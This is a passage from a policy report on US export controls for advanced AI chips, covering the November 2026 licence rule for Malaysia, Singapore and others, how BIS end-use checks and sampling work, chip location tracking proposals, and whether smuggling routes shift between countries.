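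This restores part of what the July rule removed. A Chinese company can still rent a smaller amount of computing power in Abu Dhabi without a licence, and BIS depends on G42 to find out who ultimately owns G42's customers. Dent wrote on the day the rule took effect that significant loopholes remained in the Gulf, where Chinese companies might gain access as contractors or cloud customers, with or without the knowledge of the American partner's host. Checking what happens inside a licensed data centre is a separate technical problem for BIS.

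*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) also warned that BIS might downgrade the export control status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE now has more to lose from a downgrade than it did before July. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) warned that trouble at Nvidia could also complicate Abu Dhabi's plans for its campus. The next fixed date is 6 April 2027, when the approvals of G42 and Core42 expire unless BIS decides otherwise.

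## Making chip access depend on enforcement: from the AI Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 rule

In July 2026 BIS let selected buyers in the UAE import AI chips without a licence, and in November it told most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia that they would need one. Washington can make a country's chip supply depend on its government's help against smuggling because Nvidia's best chips have no close substitute and US law still applies to them abroad.

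### The terms of the bargain

The United States offers a transit country chips, or faster access to them with less paperwork. In return, it wants the government to keep the chips out of China, for example by requiring export permits, prosecuting smugglers or letting US officials inspect data centres. US officials usually decide whether the government has done enough, and it cannot appeal to a neutral body. If they are dissatisfied, they can refuse licences, restrict more buyers or put companies on the Entity List. They cannot easily recover chips that have already arrived, so the threat works best on a country that is still building data centres and will want the next generation of hardware.

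The US government can attach conditions to a country, a company or a single shipment. A licence requirement for all advanced chips going to Malaysia, for example, is a condition on a country. It gives the Malaysian government a strong reason to act because it burdens a whole industry, but an individual Malaysian company cannot escape it by behaving well.

A condition on a company can reward that company's own good behaviour. Since October 2024, data centres in certain countries have been able to apply to become "validated end-users". BIS examines their physical security and cybersecurity in advance and, if it approves them, US exporters can supply them without a separate licence for each order, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded*. An approved company has good reason to guard its servers, but its approval depends little on whether the local police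 catch smugglers elsewhere.

A condition on a shipment is even narrower. For example, under the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register, BIS requires a laboratory test before chips leave for China. BIS learns what is being shipped, but the test has no effect after the shipment leaves.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers

The Biden administration tried to apply such conditions worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before the administration left office. BIS wanted to give access to countries and companies "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. It therefore required a licence for advanced chips worldwide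 and created exceptions.

The exceptions sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Taiwan, Japan and the United Kingdom, could import chips almost freely. China and the other arms-embargoed countries could expect refusals. Most of the world, including Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE, was in the middle tier. Each country in it could receive chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Small orders and sales to approved companies did not count towards the cap.

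The White House said that a government could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. Washington has rarely been so explicit about what a government would get for cooperating. A middle-tier government could have told its own industry that stricter export controls would raise the country's cap by 50,000 H100s. However, the tiers seem to have been based more on alliances than on countries' records of catching smugglers. Singapore, for example, was in the middle tier even though it had controlled strategic exports since 2003.

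Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. A few days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, after what Morrison Foerster describes as protests from industry and from US partners and allies. So nobody found out whether governments would have tightened their controls to get a higher cap. Any government that had started preparing got nothing in return, which may have made the next American offer harder to believe.

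The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left most of the AI Diffusion Rule's text in its regulations for another 18 months, which confused exporters. The rule had moved the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a different section of the regulations, so exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed the requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026 but let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice". For a year, foreign officials who wanted their companies to follow US rules had been unsure what one of the main rules was.

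### The export-control clause in the US-Malaysia trade agreement

The Trump administration wrote export controls into trade agreements instead. The agreement that President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 has a particularly broad clause. Malaysia agreed to work with the United States to regulate trade in sensitive technology, to align itself with unilateral US export controls, and to prevent its companies from "backfilling", which means supplying customers whom US exporters have to turn away. The United States kept its "reciprocal" tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 percent and exempted some products.

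Read literally, the clause goes much further than Malaysia's permit for AI chips. Malaysian officials would have to stop a shipment because the United States had forbidden it, which Singapore says it will not do for any country. The United States could raise its tariffs again if it judged that Malaysia had broken the agreement.

Malaysia probably does not owe this duty at present. The agreement was to take effect only after each government had notified the other that its domestic procedures were complete. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The ruling removed much of what Malaysia had bargained for and the most obvious penalty for a breach. Malaysia has not acted as though the clause binds it. On 13 November 2026 its trade ministry said it did not enforce unilateral foreign controls, which is nearly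 the opposite of what the clause requires.

The agreement was also an odd way to get help with AI chips, because Washington offered tariff concessions in return. Malaysia got no assurance about chip supplies in exchange for aligning its controls, and 13 months after the signing BIS named it as a country with a high risk of diversion.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Singapore signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, and the UAE joined the following month. The signatories share general aims, including keeping sensitive technology away from "countries of concern". The declaration is not binding, gives no signatory a right to chips, and sets no penalty for a government that neglects its export controls.

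Signing the declaration did not determine who gets chips. The UAE's status was raised six months after it signed, but Singapore faced a licence requirement eleven months after signing.

| Instrument | What Washington offered | What it asked for | Penalty for breach | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chips up to a national cap, doubled for governments that aligned their policies | Security conditions and aligned export controls | Refused licences | Never enforced, mostly withdrawn |
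| US-Malaysia agreement | Limited tariffs | Alignment with US unilateral controls | Higher tariffs | Legal force doubtful |
| Pax Silica | A partnership on supply chains | A general commitment to protect technology | None | Not binding |
| November 2026 rule | Individual licences, and an exclusion for US-owned users | Careful screening of customers, and no tolerance of evasion | Import restrictions, tighter licensing, lower status, company listings | In force and open to comment |

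### What the November 2026 rule requires in the five countries

BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice and comment, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Companies and governments can send comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may amend the rule afterwards.

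The AI Diffusion Rule had, on paper, required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS has now removed that requirement, restored the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips from anywhere to these five countries, and owners need one to transfer the chips within them.

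The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the five countries as presenting a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but a few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable". A country could have an above-average risk that Washington was willing to accept, so the wording leaves some doubt about how bad a country's record has to be. The summary doesn't give separate reasons for each country.

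#### The exclusion for US-owned users

The new requirement does not apply to chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter or other supplier reports the transaction. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese company equipping one there has to apply for a licence.

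The exclusion depends on who receives or uses the chips, so chips should not qualify just because an American company owns the building they are in. If a Malaysian company rented space from an American landlord and brought in its own servers, as Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix did with its landlords, those servers would still need a licence. The monthly reports should also give BIS a record of many of the chips it does not license.

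American ownership makes a company easier for US courts to reach, but it has nothing to do with how well the host country enforces its laws.

#### Licence reviews and shipments already on the way

A licence requirement can be little more than registration if officials normally approve applications, or effectively a ban if they normally refuse them. BIS says it will review licence applications for data centres serving Chinese companies case by case. It says in its summary that ordinary buyers in the five countries need a licence, but not how readily it will grant one. The time BIS takes to decide may matter almost as much, because an operator that waits six months for servers is paying for a data centre it cannot use.

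According to Morrison Foerster, the rule has a 30-day savings clause, which lets only qualifying goods that were already on the way finish their journey under the old rules. Counted from 19 November, the clause ends around 19 December 2026. A server still in a Taiwanese factory when the rule took effect would not qualify merely because somebody had ordered it.

The rule's 90-day period is for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. Johnson instead describes it as time for companies with pending chip sales to get licences.

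#### Data centres and foundries

The rule also requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 760 H100s reach that threshold, as do fewer of the newer chips, because each one scores higher.

A supplier needs the licence only if it knows how the data centre will use the chips. But the control also applies after the sale, so an operator that buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a large Chinese customer may then need a licence, even if it was not a party to the original sale. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that BIS has narrowed, but not abandoned, its old position that remote computing is not an export.

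The rule also makes it harder for chip foundries and packagers to treat a design from a higher-risk country as exempt from the AI chip controls.

### Whether better enforcement gets a country off the list

BIS explains how the commerce secretary can add a country, but its summary gives no test for removing one. BIS does not tell Malaysia, for example, that the requirement will end if the country licenses imports, admits a certain number of inspectors or convicts the people behind the airport shipments.

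Earlier American threats were more explicit about this. When BIS proposed a category for "Destinations of Diversion Concern" in 2007, it published criteria, and the UAE avoided the category by approving a draft law. Under the 2010 law on diversion to Iran, the President could delay the licence requirement for 12 months if a country was strengthening its controls. A minister trying to persuade colleagues to pass an unpopular law could point to a specific benefit, which Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, cannot yet do.

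The rule is clearer about penalties. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions could hurt exporters who have nothing to do with AI, such as Malaysian furniture makers. "Tolerate" is a vague standard, and US officials will decide what it means. Malaysia's police have investigated chip diversion since April 2025 without announcing a prosecution, which US officials could consider either a long inquiry or tolerance, depending on their attitude to Malaysia.

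So for now the rule mainly motivates the five governments through the threat of further penalties, though they may still earn informal rewards. A licensing officer who can check a buyer's claims with Singapore customs has more reason to approve a licence, and BIS could process licences faster for countries that host inspections. A government could also negotiate its own arrangement, as the UAE did, although the UAE had military help and very large investments to offer.

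The five countries can obtain chips more easily by attracting more American data centre operators, whose chips need no licence there regardless of how many smugglers the local police catch. If the aim was to reward enforcement, this exclusion works against that aim.

### How the governments responded

Singapore said it was studying the details and talking to US authorities and affected companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026) reported that a government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it disapproved of firms that used their Singapore links to get around or break foreign laws.

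Four days earlier, the home affairs ministry had said it did not condone companies getting around foreign controls "through fraud or dishonest practices". The new statement leaves out that qualification, so it covers more conduct, but it still does not commit Singapore to punishing a company that openly breaks US law. The wording may differ only because the two ministries drafted their statements separately.

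Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment," she told CNBC, in remarks that Ang quotes. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect operations and investment.

Johari said Malaysia was seeking details from the US embassy and trade officials about the licences and data centres that serve third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). He also said operators who want American chips must comply with American rules. That makes compliance the companies' responsibility and leaves open what Malaysia would do if one of them broke the rules. By early December Anwar had become more critical and asked two ministers to assess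 the effect on the semiconductor industry.

None of these four governments publicly refused to cooperate. They had little to gain from refusing, since BIS can apply the licence requirement without their consent and their companies would still need the chips.

### The dispute over naming cooperating countries

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that had long helped China get around the controls. He said the best American AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

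Supporters can also argue that the licence requirement fills a gap in information and is not a punishment, because a country can be at risk of diversion even if its government acts in good faith. Singapore may prosecute every fraud it finds and still be a convenient place to set up a trading company. An exporter applying for a licence must name the recipient before the chips leave, whereas Singapore's fraud cases began after the servers had gone. Malaysia admits that it does not know who imports Nvidia chips, and licence applications should at least give BIS that information.

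The governments have some grounds to take it as one, because BIS gave all three countries the same label after each had taken action. Singapore had charged people with fraud. Malaysia had introduced a permit that uses the same technical thresholds as the United States, and its customs officers had seized 102 servers. Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in 2026, as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested, according to Ang. They found unused server racks with no graphics processors, which suggests that the chips had never been installed there.

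Taiwan is not on the list, although its prosecutors have described 74 servers reaching China, in more detail than any authority in the five countries has given for a comparable shipment. Taiwan was probably left off because it makes so many chips and servers that a licence requirement could delay deliveries to American customers. The UAE also kept its exemptions. A Singaporean official could fairly conclude that being useful to Washington matters more than enforcement.

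This could weaken future cooperation. Arrests and seizures draw attention to a smuggling route, and if more restrictions follow, the next government may prefer to handle cases quietly. But the threat against countries that tolerate evasion gives governments a reason to make cases public, because without public cases they will find it harder to prove that they are doing anything. It is too early to tell which effect is stronger. The sequence of events is also poor evidence that BIS was penalising enforcement, since the immediate cause was the Megaspeed scandal.

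The way the rule was written suggests haste and distrust within the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS did not write. Only three days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was in charge of drafting. Foreign governments that want the rule changed may now have to persuade officials in several departments, some of whom do not handle licences.

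They may also have to watch Washington's relations with Beijing. Reuters reported that Commerce was "scrambling" to show that it was cracking down, and that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before meeting Xi Jinping (The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). The two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. BIS suspended its 2025 rule on affiliates of listed companies after a truce with China, which is a precedent for trading such measures away. If the November rule became part of another such deal, Washington could relax it even if enforcement in Singapore and Malaysia had not improved, or keep it even if enforcement had.

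## Checking that chips stay in licensed data centres abroad

Before BIS grants a licence, it needs to know where the AI chips will be and who will use them. The November 2026 rule requires many more buyers to provide this information, which BIS verifies mainly through end-use checks.

An inspector who visits a data centre can tell fairly well whether a chip is there, but needs the operator's records to tell who is using it and can only guess whether it will still be there next month.

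### How an end-use check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out two kinds of end-use check. It makes a pre-licence check while deciding on an application. The chips have not yet been shipped, so an officer visiting a data centre can only judge whether the company is genuine and whether the building has enough space, power and cooling. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery and can also cover goods that needed no licence, according to the bureau's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*. BIS can therefore ask to see the chips that G42 imports into the UAE under its exemption.

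The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does nearly all its checks after shipment. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, and only 54 were pre-licence checks, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-licence check for every 560 applications.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the steps in a check. A specialist in the United States searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for a risky shipment or buyer, and tries to get the invoice and shipping documents from the exporter. The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges a date through the US embassy. The foreign government can refuse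 the check at this point.

On site, the officer confirms that the goods are there and that the company is using them as it declared. The obvious way to check AI servers is to compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. Ideally the officer checks the serial numbers of the chips as well as those of the servers, because the chips are what a smuggler wants. The officer can also interview managers about the company's customers and owners, as BIS did at Megaspeed in June 2025, and collect documents and photographs.

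Finally, the officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the company is complying, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of diversion or another violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company did not cooperate or the officer could not find it. A supervisor in the United States makes the final decision.

### What follows a bad result or a refusal

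A company that prevents a check may face closer scrutiny of its licence applications, or BIS may put it on the Unverified List or the Entity List, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*. The Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. It is a milder penalty than the Entity List and does not imply that the company diverted anything. A company can be rated unverified because its government blocked the visit.

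BIS has often failed to follow up on unverified checks. Its specialists are supposed to put every party with an unverified result on an internal watch list, which flags the party if it later applies for a licence. The auditors examined 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus from the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. In 15 cases BIS had not added the party to the watch list, and in another 19 it did so only after the auditors asked. Specialists admitted they should have nominated 19 parties for the Unverified List but had not. One company that supposedly received goods in Hong Kong had not answered BIS and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

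A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), found similar problems with checks in China and Hong Kong. BIS had approved 642 post-shipment verifications there over five years, and 99 were still open in its records. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and managers learned this only from the auditors. Neither audit was specifically about AI chips, but a government that accepts some political difficulty to host checks may reasonably expect BIS to act on the results.

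### Officers, countries and results

In July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and wanted 65, the head of the agency told Congress (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) describes the 25 as export control officers, who do most of the checks, and notes that Congress still had to approve the money. BIS had only 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

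BIS wrote its undated description of the programme before the expansion, when there were 11 posts. The description shows how large an area each officer had to cover.

| Post | Officers | Countries covered |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Taipei | 1 | Not specified |
| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
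| Dubai | 1 | UAE, Israel, Malta |
| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
| Frankfurt | 2 | EU countries, Switzerland |
| Helsinki | 1 | Not specified |

The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* describes the Singapore post as even more stretched, with one officer covering all of South-East Asia and Australia. BIS may have sent some of its newer officers there.

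Officers abroad carried out about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks in 2025. If there were 12 of them, each did about 135. BIS doesn't appear to have published a count of foreign data centres that hold controlled chips, but Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects, though some may be unfinished or hold no such chips. Visiting each one once a year would take up most of one officer's checks, leaving about 18 for Singapore and Australia and for every other kind of controlled product. At the same pace, 65 officers could do almost 8,800 checks a year, which would make regular visits to large data centres realistic.

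BIS also sends agents from the United States and uses other government staff. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined checks on firearms exports and warned that BIS gave trade officials no guidance for this work. BIS therefore could not be confident that these officials were qualified and impartial. The same concern applies to data centres, since in the Keelung case the people who visited the site included employees of the companies selling the servers.

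The auditors' figures on results cover 676 Russia and Belarus checks, of which 38 (5.6 percent) were unfavourable and 94 (13.9 percent) were unverified. BIS cites the combined figure of almost 20 percent as evidence that its checks work. In 2025, just under a third of the cases that the State Department closed in its separate programme for arms exports were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials deliberately choose suspicious cases, so a high rate of bad results may mean only that they choose well. Neither figure is an estimate of how many AI chips have gone missing.

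The auditors also complained that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exports. BIS replied that most US exports are outside its authority or, like farm products, pose little risk. That is a fair objection, but BIS also rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage hasty visits. The auditors pointed out that BIS already sets annual targets for checks. BIS could fairly easily work out how many shipments of AI servers to check, because the servers are expensive and relatively few companies buy them in bulk.

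### What a sample of 60 chips can show

An officer can detect missing chips by checking a random sample instead of counting every chip. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips, but 500 of them (5 percent) are missing. The officer picks 60 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 95 percent chance of being a chip that is still there, so the chance that all 60 are there is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. The officer will therefore discover that at least one chip is missing about 95 percent of the time.

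The size of the data centre makes almost no difference. Sixty picks would work about as well for 100,000 chips if 5 percent were missing. The share missing matters much more:

| Missing from 10,000 chips | Chance that 60 random picks find a gap |
|---|---|
| 500 | 95 percent |
| 100 | 45 percent |
| 8, or one typical server | 5 percent |

To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 100 chips had gone, the officer would need to check about 300.

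Officers also have to pick chips from across the data centre, because chips usually leave in whole servers. Opening eight servers and reading the serial numbers of all 64 chips inside would save time, but it would count as only eight independent picks. If 5 percent of the servers were missing, this check would detect a missing server only about a third of the time.

The calculation fails if the sample is not random. An operator that chooses which room the officer sees can pick one with no chips missing. Advance notice also gives a dishonest operator time to prepare, so *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. BIS usually cannot arrive unannounced because it needs the host's consent, but its officer can keep the chosen serial numbers secret until the visit begins.

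The list must also be accurate and complete. If the operator lists only the 9,500 chips it still has, the officer will find all 60 chips in the sample and won't detect that any are missing. The serial numbers should therefore come from Nvidia or the server maker, although even their records may not cover resold servers. A missing chip gives the officer a reason to count the rest, but it doesn't prove smuggling, since the chip may be away for repair or somebody may have recorded the wrong number.

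### Users, removals and the other methods

An inspector who counts every chip correctly still learns little about who is using them, since customers can rent them remotely. To find out, the inspector would need contracts, payment records and information about who owns the customers. The count is also valid only for the day of the visit, and at 135 checks per officer a year, BIS may not return for a long time.

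The other methods differ in which of the three questions they help to answer. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Method | Is the chip there? | Who uses it? | Will it be there next month? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | Yes, if the sample is sound | Partly, from records and interviews | No | In force, with the host's consent |
| Approved data centre | Only if someone inspects later | Partly, from vetting | Approval gives a reason to keep it | Voluntary |
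| Reports to BIS | Only if the report is true | Yes, if customers are honest | Regular reports may show a change | Compulsory for some suppliers and operators |
| Independent audit | Yes, if the auditor can count | Yes, with access to customer records | Only if repeated | Mostly voluntary |
| Monitored facility | Yes, continuously | Yes, if records are complete | Can reveal removal quickly | Depends on the agreement |
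| Location reporting | Approximately | No | Can reveal a move afterwards | Proposed in Congress |

#### Approved and monitored data centres

Suppliers to a data centre approved as a "validated end-user" don't have to apply for a licence for each order. BIS can revoke this approval, but doing so stops only future deliveries. In September 2025, it revoked approvals that had let foreign-owned chip factories in China import equipment without individual licences under the wider validated end-user programme.

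A monitored facility keeps continuous records of who enters, what equipment comes and goes, and which customers use the machines. These records can reassure Washington only if someone independent of the operator can examine them. The most important test is Core42, G42's cloud computing company in the UAE, because it can import chips without a licence. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has argued that the UAE's improved export status will strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

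That is plausible to the extent that Core42 now has an approval it could lose, but the July 2026 rule does not provide for outside monitoring. In its annual report, BIS refers to "strong security conditions" in the partnership with the UAE. If these include continuous outside monitoring, the governments could make the arrangement much more convincing by publishing its terms.

#### Reports and audits

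Reporting duties are the most widely used of the alternatives. BIS has written them into licences, and the November 2026 rule imposes them on suppliers of US-owned companies in the five named countries. BIS says the same rule requires data centres to investigate whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers. These duties help when operators are honest, but BIS still needs visits or other evidence to catch a false report.

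An independent auditor could both count the chips and examine the customer accounts. Megaspeed chose and is paying a US law firm to do such a review. An audit would be more credible if BIS chose the auditor and received the results directly.

Data centre employees may notice chips being removed when an annual inspection would miss it. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The House must also pass the bill before it can become law.

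### Chips that report their location

The time a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place can help to show where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret digital key, or another machine could answer for it.

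A slow response is less informative, because a busy network can delay a signal from a chip that has not moved. No response is also ambiguous, since the chip may be broken, switched off or disconnected for security. In both cases, BIS can use the result to decide where to send an officer, which would be useful because it has so few.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some method of detecting diversion. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing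 in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that adding a location check would require little technical change because chips already transmit data about temperature and power use. Trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale, and the group replies that only deployment can provide it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The danger depends heavily on the design, since a chip that only answers a timing signal gives an attacker less to exploit than one that accepts commands from outside.

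The bill might not lead to location signals. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and the Commerce Department would choose the method, according to Rehman. Company attestations are another option. If Commerce accepted those alone, the law would add little to the statements that buyers already make.

By July, Senate leaders planned to include the bill in the annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, Senator Banks's office, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to include it, and that the full package could appear within days. Both chambers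 still had to pass it and the president had to sign it.

The House committee's text would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so it might not apply until the end of 2027. The requirement would cover exports, re-exports and transfers of chips within a foreign country. It does not seem to cover a chip that is already in a Malaysian data centre and stays with the same owner, so BIS would still have to rely on visits and records for the servers most buyers have today.

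## Whether smuggling routes move when one country tightens

Permits and inspections in one country do little to keep chips out of China if smugglers can easily switch to another country. Economists and criminologists call this switch displacement. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) uses the term "balloon effect", borrowed from research on illicit markets.

### A measure of displacement

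A simple measure of displacement is the rise in smuggling on other routes divided by the fall on the tightened one. Suppose Malaysia tightens its controls, 1,000 fewer servers a year reach China through its ports, and 700 more go through Thailand and Indonesia. Displacement is 700 divided by 1,000, or 70 percent. China gets 300 fewer servers a year, so the crackdown has reduced smuggling even though most of the lost traffic moved to other routes. The total would stay the same only if displacement were 100 percent.

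Both figures have to be compared with what would have happened without the crackdown. If Chinese demand is growing fast, a tightened route may carry as many servers as the year before but far fewer than it otherwise would have.

Smugglers' customers can also use chips abroad instead of importing them by a new route, and a count of smuggled servers would not include this. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Fortune (2025).

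### Known routes and the dates of crackdowns

Singapore raided server buyers on 26 February 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list on 10 June, and Malaysia's permit rule took effect on 14 July. If smugglers responded by changing routes, the new routes should appear after those dates.

| Period of shipments | Alleged or reported route to China | Fit with displacement |
|---|---|---|
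| 2023 to 2025 | Vietnam, India and Malaysia, some via Hong Kong | Weak: began before the crackdowns |
| November 2024 | United States, Singapore, Hong Kong | None: before the crackdowns |
| October 2024 to January 2025 | Thailand and Malaysia | None: before the crackdowns |
| 2024 to 2025 | Taiwan, then a company reportedly based in Bangkok | Mixed: began earlier, with heavy traffic after Singapore's raids |
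| After September 2025 | Taiwan, then Indonesia, Japan or directly | Possible for Indonesia |
| June and October 2026 | Kuala Lumpur airport, final destination undisclosed | Against: Malaysia still in use |

At first, Thailand looks like the clearest case of displacement. In the case against Supermicro's co-founder, US prosecutors say that a front company bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The servers came from Taiwan, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that about $510 million of them went to China in the three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. This was roughly two months after Singapore's raids. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identifies the buyer as a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI effort.

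But the company was already buying servers in 2024. In a separate Florida case, prosecutors said 400 Nvidia A100 chips had gone to China between October 2024 and January 2025 in a scheme that used Thailand and Malaysia, according to Fortune (2026). There were also other reasons to hurry in the spring of 2025. In April the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, which pushed Chinese buyers towards smuggled hardware, and the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply from 15 May.

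The Thai route was also too large to consist mainly of business that had left Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the chips allegedly diverted in the Supermicro case at the equivalent of about 141,000 Nvidia H100s, and those in the Singapore cases against Aperia and Li Ming at about 15,600 combined. Unless the raids scared off far more traffic than police have alleged, displacement from Singapore could explain only about a tenth of the Thai total.

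The evidence for Indonesia is a little better. Of the 74 servers that reached China in the Keelung case, 50 went through Indonesia, and the group bought them after Malaysia introduced its permit. The permit gave smugglers a new reason to avoid Malaysia that autumn, but prosecutors have not said that the group ever shipped through Malaysia. The permit also can't explain the group's route through Japan, because the group took over its company there in February 2025, five months before Malaysia introduced the permit.

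Vietnam and India are old smuggling routes. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found records of chips flown to China on Malaysia Airlines and of A100s that Malaysian companies imported from India in 2024. Singapore was also a stopover before its crackdown. In November 2024 a courier flew 60 boards of H100s from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong, according to The Wire China. The buyer had told the seller, Lenovo, that the chips would stay in the United States.

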